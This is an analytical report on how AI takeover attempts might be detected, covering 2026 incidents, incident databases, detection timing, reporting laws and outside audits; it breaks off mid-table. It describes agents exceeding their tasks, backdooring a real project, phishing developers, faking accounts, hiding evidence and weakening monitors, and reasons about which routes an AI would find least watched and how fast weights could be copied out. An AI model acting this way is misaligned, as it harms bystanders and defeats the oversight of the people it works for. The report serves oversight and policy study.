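| Chance of noticing a transfer that happens | No report if cyber-led | No report if persuasion-led | Shift towards persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 92% | 98% | 1.07 to 1 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | None |

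Finding no such transfer is also evidence that nothing is wrong, though it is much stronger evidence against a cyber-led attempt than against a persuasion-led one. If 5% of ordinary companies have such a transfer, a careful search that finds none favours "nothing is wrong" over a cyber-led attempt by almost 5 to 1, but over a persuasion-led attempt by only about 1.2 to 1.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search that found three break-ins by the company's models had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Until someone checked them, the lack of reported incidents in those tests was not evidence that none had occurred.

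The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The lack of other serious incidents is much stronger evidence here, partly because the search found the ones Anthropic already knew about. But four incidents are a small test, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

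Using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude also poses a problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed one of the incidents. The model's mistaken reasoning had made its actions look legitimate.

### A hacking test that turned into deception

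The AISI study followed a July 2026 incident in the institute's own tests. The incident shows how hard it can be to assign a real case to one route. AISI had challenged several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real software project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

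*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes what the agent did after the permitted approaches failed. The agent noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It looked for a project that the machine might download software from, and chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It then opened an account and proposed a code change containing hidden malware to the project.

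Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the malware and warned the project's maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent removed the malicious part, claimed it had been left in by accident, and used a second account to pose as a satisfied user. It also sent phishing emails to two developers and hid instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant in another project. The maintainer rejected the change.

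Each observer saw a different kind of incident. The conclusions in the table are what someone with only that evidence might reasonably have thought.

| Observer | What they could see | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reading only the comments | Two accounts supporting a code change | A keen contributor with a happy user, or fake reviews |
| Someone who ran only the code | Hidden malware | A criminal attacking the project's users |
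| A developer who received only an email | A stranger's message with a harmful download | Ordinary phishing |
| AISI's security team, before it read the transcripts | Data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from | A leak or a hacked machine |

None of these conclusions involves an AI, and only the AISI team could read the agent's transcripts. Demir, who saw both the code and the comments, told Reuters that he did not realise he was arguing with an AI. The replies from the two accounts made him doubt his finding until he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed it. Software that searches for clusters of similar accounts would have been little help, because there were only two.

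The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that AISI considered the agent's main strategy social, unlike the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But the agent was deceiving people so that its code would run on a computer. Judged by that goal, the attempt was cyber-led, with persuasion as a tool. Asking what the AI would have gained if the deception had worked helps identify the route. Votes or donations suggest a persuasion-led route, a password or approved code suggests a cyber-led one, and a delivery of restricted materials suggests a weapons-led one.

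### Two accounts of why it happened

AISI's *Incident Report* concludes that the agent was trying to complete its task and that its deception was a by-product. The agent was not trying to take over anything. AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs it also mistakenly gave instructions that ruled out the intended solution. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with the correct instructions.

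Of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI found, Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. Anthropic's emphasis changed as it learned more. In August it said the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about safe testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, Constantin reports, it was calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

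The replays that Järviniemi and colleagues ran support the harsher judgement. They restarted the agent just before the attack, with a simulated internet, and edited its summary of its earlier work. Some versions contained 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with those edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25.

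When asked directly, the same model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. An investigator who questioned the agent about its plans would have got a sensible answer that poorly predicted its behavior.

### Would an AI choose the least-watched route?

Human attackers often move to less protected targets. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports had reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking had increased. An AI that planned carefully would have the same reason to avoid whatever people watch most closely.

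But the least-watched route may also be the least likely to work. Suppose an intrusion has a 50% chance of going unnoticed and, if it does, a 20% chance of succeeding, which makes its overall chance 10%. Suppose a persuasion campaign has a 90% chance of going unnoticed but only a 5% chance of then succeeding, which makes its overall chance 4.5%. The AI would do better with the intrusion, even though people watch for it more closely.

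If defenders cut the intrusion's chance of going unnoticed to 20%, its overall chance of success falls to 4%, and persuasion, at 4.5%, becomes the better choice. The extra monitoring is worthwhile because it lowers the AI's best chance from 10% to 4.5%. Once the AI has switched to persuasion, monitoring intrusions even more closely would achieve nothing. Watching for false identities or hidden money would still help, because it makes several routes harder at once.

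The AI would also have to know who was watching. In the AISI test, Mythos 5 worked hard to fool the people reviewing its code, even timing its fake endorsements to look independent. But it used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions, which set off AISI's alarm. The agent seems to have used whatever route was available, without much regard for whether its own network was being watched.

A larger experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues suggests that obstacles influence what some models try. They ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.5 in none. When Mythos 5 or GPT-5.5 made no attempt, its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore weak evidence about what it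 would do on a route with fewer barriers. Opus 5 made an attempt in 1% of runs, and when it didn't, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task.

Anthropic's later models also attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they recognised more often that they were in an alignment test, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement this explained. If a model behaves well mainly when it recognises a test, it can already tell whether it is being watched. An AI would need the same ability to choose between routes by how closely people watch each one.

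This affects what investigators should conclude when they find no signs. If they have good evidence that an AI has escaped, and thorough searches of the networks it might attack have found nothing, they should next search the places nobody has checked. Without that evidence, the fact that nobody has checked a place is no reason for suspicion.

### Can responding to the wrong route do harm?

AISI could stop its agents without knowing which route they were taking, and over the following days it worked out what they had done. GitHub could act only against accounts. It suspended an account that an agent had used to publish malicious code, and the agent appealed.

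A wrong guess wastes outsiders' time and can also warn the AI. When Demir publicly exposed the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history to hide the evidence and considered returning under a new identity. The warning was still worth giving because it protected the project. A public warning about the wrong route would reveal the investigation without blocking the route the AI was actually taking. It could also hurt bystanders, for instance if a platform removed genuine activists or a supplier stopped deliveries to a vaccine laboratory.

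Investigators should sometimes check a less likely route first because delay there would do more damage. For example, they might think there is a 70% chance that an escaped agent is taking a cyber-led route and a 5% chance that it is taking a weapons-led one. If a day's delay would cost $10 million in the first case and $1 billion in the second, the expected cost of waiting a day is $7 million for the cyber-led route and $50 million for the weapons-led one. They should therefore start by asking DNA suppliers to check recent orders, even though the suppliers will probably find nothing. A quiet request would do little harm if the guess was wrong.

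## Which signs can be measured today, and which would come too late?

A DNA supplier can hold a suspicious order until someone checks it. Most other signs of a takeover attempt would take days to months to reach anyone able to act, and by then the AI might have what it needed. Researchers already count cases of misbehaving AI agents, and the numbers are rising, but they don't show whether an AI would use persuasion, cyberattack or weapons. The incidents of summer 2026 led to pauses in training, outside reviews and official inquiries, but none of these gave governments a faster way to stop an agent.

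### The timing test

A sign is useful only if it passes this test:

lead time > detection delay + response time

Lead time is the time from a sign's first appearance to the harm. Detection delay is the time from that first appearance until someone who can act recognises the sign. Response time is how long that person then needs to prevent the harm.

If an intruder will do serious damage 15 days after its first odd login, and the security team needs one day to shut it out, the team has 14 days to notice. The median time to discovery in the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 was also 14 days, so a team with that record would be in time in only about half of such cases. In the Hugging Face case, the first known message between agents came 60 days before the attack, but OpenAI recognised its own part 69 days after that message, so even an instant response would have been too late.

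Lead time is the hardest of the three to estimate because, as Grabo found, the same preparations can come months or only days before an attack. The table therefore gives only the delays. Those marked "estimate" are rough judgements, and the others come from measurements or single cases.

| Sign | Measured today? | Typical delay | What could still be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that all push one claim | Partly; quiet campaigns escape | Weeks to months (estimate) | Remove the accounts and warn their audience |
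| A large shift in opinion | Measured, but not its cause | A month or more (estimate) | Look for the cause, unless people have already voted |
| A chatbot that starts to favour one side | Partly, through occasional audits | Days to weeks if somebody repeats the audit often (estimate) | Correct the chatbot before most users have discussed the subject |
| A chatbot that asks users to save it | Not measured, as far as published figures show | Days, if its provider kept count (estimate) | Correct or withdraw the model |
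| Odd logins and new privileges | Measured | A median of 14 days, mostly for human intruders | Shut the intruder out; stolen data stays stolen |
| Unexplained use of chips | Partly | Seconds for a decoy password; about a month for a 1% diversion (estimate) | Stop the job or close the account; copies elsewhere keep running |
| A flagged DNA order | Partly; some suppliers don't screen | Hours to days (estimate) | Refuse the order |
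| Laboratory work that doesn't fit its stated purpose | Not measured | About two years in the Las Vegas case | Seize the material, if nobody has used it |
| A new virus in sewage | Partly; few places look | At best seven days after sampling, plus the time the virus takes to spread (estimate) | Isolate patients and start work on vaccines |

The DNA order passes the test almost automatically, because the supplier keeps the goods until the check is finished. A slow check delays honest customers but doesn't help an attacker. Companies could treat other steps the same way, for example by holding a very large outgoing transfer until a person approves it. This is practical only for steps that are rare or can wait, so a social media company couldn't hold every post for a day.

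### Too slow for an alarm, too fast for a response

A slow plan can succeed without ever crossing an alarm threshold. Suppose an AI moves national opinion by half a point a month. A pollster who compares each month's poll of 1,000 people with the previous one needs a change of about 4.4 points to call it significant, so almost any alarm would be due to chance. After two years, opinion would have moved 12 points. Comparing the latest poll with the first would easily show this, but many other events in those two years could also explain the change.

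Alarms inside a company can fail in the same way. An alarm that sounds only when agents break at least twice as many rules as in the previous month will miss a steady rise of 20% a month, even though after a year the agents will be breaking about nine times as many. Comparing each month with a fixed starting point solves this, as long as people don't keep resetting that point because the new level has come to seem normal.

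A threshold can also depend on the wrong thing. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) rated the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its warning scale. It found five of its seven indicators in them, including deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern in real use, and the best-known incidents began in tests, so the rating follows the scale's rules. But the agents broke into real organisations, and agents could attack many more from inside tests without raising the level.

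A fast plan may leave no time to respond, even with an excellent detector. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, an AI could copy that much data in about 13 minutes. If a detector recognised the transfer within five minutes, but a person needed another 15 to read the alert and cut the connection, the copy would already be complete.

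The company could let software cut the connection automatically, though false alarms would sometimes interrupt real work. It could also slow the connection. At 10 megabits a second, the same transfer would take about nine days, long enough for people to investigate. The limit would have to be high enough for the model to keep answering customers, and an AI might compress the file first to send it faster. Even so, slowing the transfer may cost less than building a better detector.

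Planning can also shorten the response. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues recommend preparing comprehensive emergency protocols. Without them, officials would spend the first hours finding out who to call and what they were allowed to order.

### What researchers already count

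The most systematic public count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with money from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method. Software searches X for posts that combine AI terms with words suggesting scheming and include a screenshot or a link to a shared chat. It scores each report out of 9, keeps those that score at least 5, and merges duplicates.

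Between October 2025 and March 2026, this produced 698 incidents from 183,420 transcripts, or about one in 263. The software searched for complaints, and most conversations never appear on X, so the ratio doesn't measure how often AI systems misbehave.

The trend is more informative. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Growing interest therefore probably can't explain the whole increase, but growing use of agents might. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, the number of incidents per task hardly changed. Only the companies that run the models could supply the number of tasks.

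The count has since risen further, from 158 incidents in June 2026 to 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written summary, gives an average of 11.3 incidents a day for the 30 days to 7 August, the highest so far. Sources disagree about whether the total of 1,664 covers only 2026. In some cases, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), agents pretended to be their human controllers or copied a user's writing style to approve their own requests. Most incidents caused no significant harm, but a growing share showed more severe deception.

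Publicity may explain some of July's increase. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and users who read about it may have been more likely to post about their own agents. The observatory cautions that its figures depend on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to report problems, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026).

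Relying on X also leaves out incidents inside AI companies and those involving unsupervised agents. Incidents inside companies may far exceed the public count. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Databases built mainly from news stories produce very different numbers. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May through July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), less than half of what the observatory counted in July alone. The OECD's incident monitor put the observatory's July figures, which covered more than 300 incidents, into a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). News-based databases can also take weeks or months to add a case. Shaffer Shane and colleagues hope that monitoring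 posts could eventually give warnings within minutes, though that would depend on a user noticing the problem and posting about it.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller and more detailed. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents (21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models), and two from companies that asked not to be named.

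METR rates how far each agent knowingly went beyond its task and how hard it tried to hide this. The ratings depend on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent, which makes them more useful for planning a defence than a count of cases. Twenty-five cases involved both overreach and deception, and in five of them the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. In the most severe cases, the agents came close to doing what a minimal rogue deployment (an AI running outside its developer's control) would have required. METR thought the agents were far from able to keep such a deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down.

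The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating but included only the most interesting. Anthropic may feature prominently only because it publishes more than its competitors. METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

One of its reassuring findings is already out of date. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. According to *OpenAI agents weaken monitors at an oversight threshold* (Linford, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened its internal monitors. In the same month, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system during three weeks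 of testing.

### Why these counts don't point to a route

The observatory looks for concealment and for conflict with the user's intentions, and METR looks for overreach and deception. An AI might need all of these whether it used persuasion, cyberattack or weapons, so finding them doesn't help to identify which route it is taking. For example, an agent that forges its user's approval could go on to delete files, message voters or order laboratory supplies.

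Sorting the incidents by task wouldn't solve the problem, because the samples overrepresent software work. X attracts people who use AI professionally, including many who work with coding agents, and METR's tests largely involve software. A large share of the incidents would therefore involve computers even if agents misbehaved just as often in other work.

Recording what each agent gained, such as a password or a person's cooperation, would help. Even then, a hundred unrelated agents that each took a password would not be one cyber-led takeover attempt.

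### Would a warning shot change anything?

Some people expect a "warning shot", an alarming but survivable event that persuades governments to act. *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 web page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against relying on one. It says early signs tend to come from weak systems in artificial tests, where people can dismiss them, and each sign makes the next less newsworthy. People could also draw different lessons from a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might respond that the world needed better AI to defend itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would give no warning at all.

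Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is COVID-19. The pandemic could have led governments to ban the riskiest virus research, whatever the pandemic's origin, but that research continued largely as before. They accept that a shock can produce a drastic response if people in power already want one, as when the September 11 attacks led to the invasion of Iraq. They conclude that preparation has to come before the shock.

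The summer of 2026 was a fairly easy test for governments because the agents had attacked real organisations, their developers admitted it, and the damage was small enough that nobody had a disaster to deal with. Several things did change.

- **Companies:** OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, for the second time since July, and let outsiders examine both the July attack and its monitoring.
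- **Congress:** Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry with 16 questions for OpenAI, and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter, as midian182, in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, reported. METR's president gave written testimony to the Senate.
- **The European Union:** In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first enforcement requests under the AI Act, according to Linford (2026), in *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents*.
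- **Proposals:** Rep. Lieu's office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) called for a way to shut models down. Three state lawmakers asked companies for a safety pact and called the incidents a "warning shot", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

This was more than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares saw in response to earlier signs, but other evidence fits their argument better. A senator's letter published by Capitol Releases (2026) cites an OpenAI employee's remark that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, so staff were already familiar with what alarmed the public. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, thought an American AI safety law before the November election might be a remote possibility. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion from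 investors when it went public on 19 November, the day after critics released a statement about the risks it was taking, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks work for the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement.

Yudkowsky and Soares want the race towards superintelligence to stop, so by their standard the response has failed. The timing test is a more modest standard, and better monitoring may have brought OpenAI closer to meeting it by reducing detection delays inside the company. Response times outside the companies have probably changed less, because questions and hearings don't give officials the means to stop an agent. The observatory has asked governments to create emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily, which would give officials such means.

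Fortune (2026) makes a related case for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. It quotes a comparison with air crashes, where the public would be furious if the manufacturer limited the investigation. But a larger response isn't necessarily better. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes the warnings seriously but objects to using them as an excuse to entrench American AI companies or escalate rivalry with China.

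### Less time to respond

Governments often need months or years to act, and AI systems improve considerably in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure the length of tasks, largely software work, by how long they take skilled people. They estimate that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach about 27 hours.

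| Delay | Growth in task length at that rate |
|---|---|
| 14 days, the median time to discover an intrusion | 9% |
| 85 days, from OpenAI's July announcement to the EU's requests | 71% |
| One year | Tenfold |

If a law took a year to pass, it would therefore apply to agents that could handle tasks ten times as long as those lawmakers had in mind. More capable agents might also cause serious harm sooner after their first suspicious act, which would shorten the lead time. Defenders can use the same models to detect and analyse attacks faster, but they can't use them to speed up legislation.

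The growth rate is better established than the 27-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Models have also made less progress on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend is therefore better evidence about hacking than about running a long political campaign or a weapons programme.

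Progress could also speed up if AI takes over more of the research. According to Newsroom America, a METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the figure, which greatly affects how much time they have.

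Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments may also lose the ability to restrain AI. They could now do this by controlling large training runs, because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. Once the model is trained, a few chips can run it, so restraining its use would mean monitoring far more places.

He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose this option. He considers four reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. The last group includes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued improvement in training methods. By the estimates he cites, these improvements cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If those rates continued and training time stayed the same, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 10 in about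 six years at the slower rate, or in less than two years at the faster one. Inspectors would then have to monitor clusters small enough to fit in an office.

A warning that would be early enough today could therefore come too late in a few years, even if people noticed it just as quickly. Barnett thinks nobody may know when the point of no return has passed, and he recommends preserving the option now, when he expects the cost to be relatively small. His plan assumes that governments want strong assurance that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model. He accepts that much of the plan would be less useful to a government willing to take more risk, for instance by relying mainly on legal liability.

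## Who watches for each kind of sign, and where are the gaps?

Someone is watching each route to an AI takeover, but most watchers see only one kind of evidence, and few have to share it with those watching the other routes. Laws on reporting AI incidents mostly cover harm that has already happened. In autumn 2026 governments began to demand more from AI companies, but no organisation has the job of combining signs of persuasion, intrusion and weapons work.

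### The watchers

| Watcher | What it can do | What it sees | Whom it has to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media platforms | Remove accounts | Posts, logins, devices, payments | Usually nobody, if a campaign breaks no law |
| AI companies | Stop a model or ban a user | Conversations and agents' logs | Regulators, after some serious incidents |
| Foreign-influence units of the EU and France | Publish findings and advise governments | Mostly public posts | Their own governments |
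| Cloud and security companies | Suspend a customer or shut out an intruder | Networks, logs, bills | Their customers and, in the EU, often a regulator |
| CISA (US) and the National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Mainly advise and help victims; CISA can also give orders to civilian federal agencies | Reports from victims, companies and other agencies | Other parts of government; they choose what to tell the public |
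| AI institutes in the US and UK | Test models that companies provide | Test results | Depends on their agreements with companies |
| DNA suppliers | Refuse an order | The sequence and the customer | Federal authorities, if they take part in the new US policy |
| Export-control offices | Refuse a licence | Applications and shipping records | Other agencies and, in some cases, allied governments |
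| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Inspect chemical sites | Declarations and samples | Its member governments |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspect nuclear sites | Records of nuclear material, cameras, seals | Its board, which can go to the UN Security Council |
| National health agencies | Investigate and contain outbreaks | Cases and test results | The World Health Organization (WHO), within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency |

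The public bodies that watch for persuasion look for foreign campaigns. France set up VIGINUM in 2021 to find campaigns that are misleading, are spread artificially, involve a foreign actor and threaten the country's fundamental interests. A French company's chatbot that used true statements to argue against its own replacement would fail at least two of these four tests.

The United States closed or cut most of its units for tracking foreign influence operations in 2025. The FBI disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force in February, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation in April. In August, the Director of National Intelligence announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The administration argued that this work had led to the censorship of Americans. Much of the monitoring is now left to platforms and AI companies, which decide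 for themselves what to publish.

More organisations watch for intrusions, but the public ones have limited power. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. A 2022 law requires it to make critical infrastructure companies report major incidents within 72 hours, but CISA had not finished the necessary rules by the start of 2026. The two AI institutes began without legal power to demand a model or its logs.

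Only the weapons route has international inspectors, and they cover chemical and nuclear weapons. Any member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can ask it to inspect another member's site at short notice, though no country is known to have done so. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five members have a veto.

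These treaties bind governments, so if an AI hired a private laboratory, the host country would be responsible for finding it. The Reedley case showed how long that can take. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, which may slow the exchange of information about an outbreak.

### What AI developers have to report

| Rule | Events covered | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
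| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or stealing a model's weights; other catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
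| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act | "Serious incidents", such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| The EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model that copies out its own weights | The AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

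The state deadlines come from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an analysis for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank. Fischer and Presta add that an Illinois law with the same 72-hour limit also takes effect at the start of 2027. They think none of the breakouts up to the end of November 2026 clearly met the states' definition of a reportable incident.

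That is partly because most of California's categories apply only after somebody has been hurt. Only the deception category could work as an early warning, and it requires the developer to judge whether its own model has made a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's code works better as an early warning because it covers a breach even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but Meta refused.

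A short deadline also helps less than it might seem, because it starts only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover its agent's break-in at the Australian government portal. It took about four more to tell the government, in an email that Fischer and Presta say it sent to a general public inbox. A 72-hour rule that covered the breach would have removed most of those last four weeks, but it wouldn't have made OpenAI discover the break-in sooner. The state and EU reports also go to regulators, so a victim might still not be told.

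Lawyers disagree about which AI incidents must be reported under EU law. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the attack on Hugging Face reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta say the law's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes even that attack, because it caused no death, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

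Companies have to decide this before any court does. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but filed no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but a regulator that learns of incidents from other sources can't be sure how many it has missed.

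Enforcement has only started. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation. But on 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

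No American federal law clearly requires companies to report a breakout. But in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It acted after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The task force has put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies have also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

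Anthropic reported the visa applications itself. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Both incidents became public, but the timing depended on the company.

A good reporting system also has to specify what a report contains. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and share them with investigators on request. These records could show, for example, whether an agent misunderstood its task or followed instructions hidden in a web page. Preventing a similar incident depends on knowing which happened, and a victim usually can't tell.

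Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices in designing such a system, including who reports, whether reporters stay anonymous, and whether near misses count. Most of the 2026 incidents were closer to near misses than to disasters. One model for collecting them is the confidential system NASA has run since 1976, in which pilots and others in aviation can report mistakes that hurt nobody. Regulators waive some penalties for people who report. An AI company would probably report more under similar terms, though the public might object to waiving penalties for a company that had broken into somebody's computers.

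### What outside reviewers can check

Even a complete incident report doesn't show whether the company would have noticed something worse. METR tried to judge this for Anthropic in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026.

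Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability is weak reassurance, because capability is changing faster than the other parts of the argument.

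The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That change in their assessment is a strong argument for outside access. But they had only the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

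METR has had more access since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The next month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. An outsider's view is especially useful here because a company that admits to crossing a threshold may have to slow down.

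Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. Anthropic found the transcripts containing its fourth break-in while assembling material to share with METR.

The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The October review shows that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions, but it doesn't rebut the point about authority, because METR could not have made Anthropic act on them.

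*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline makes outside scrutiny depend less on each company's goodwill, but an auditor that a company hires may still worry about losing the contract.

### One plan, five separate records

The table lists the steps a hypothetical unreleased model takes over two months while working as a coding agent inside an American AI company.

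| Step | Who could notice | Where the evidence stops |
|---|---|---|
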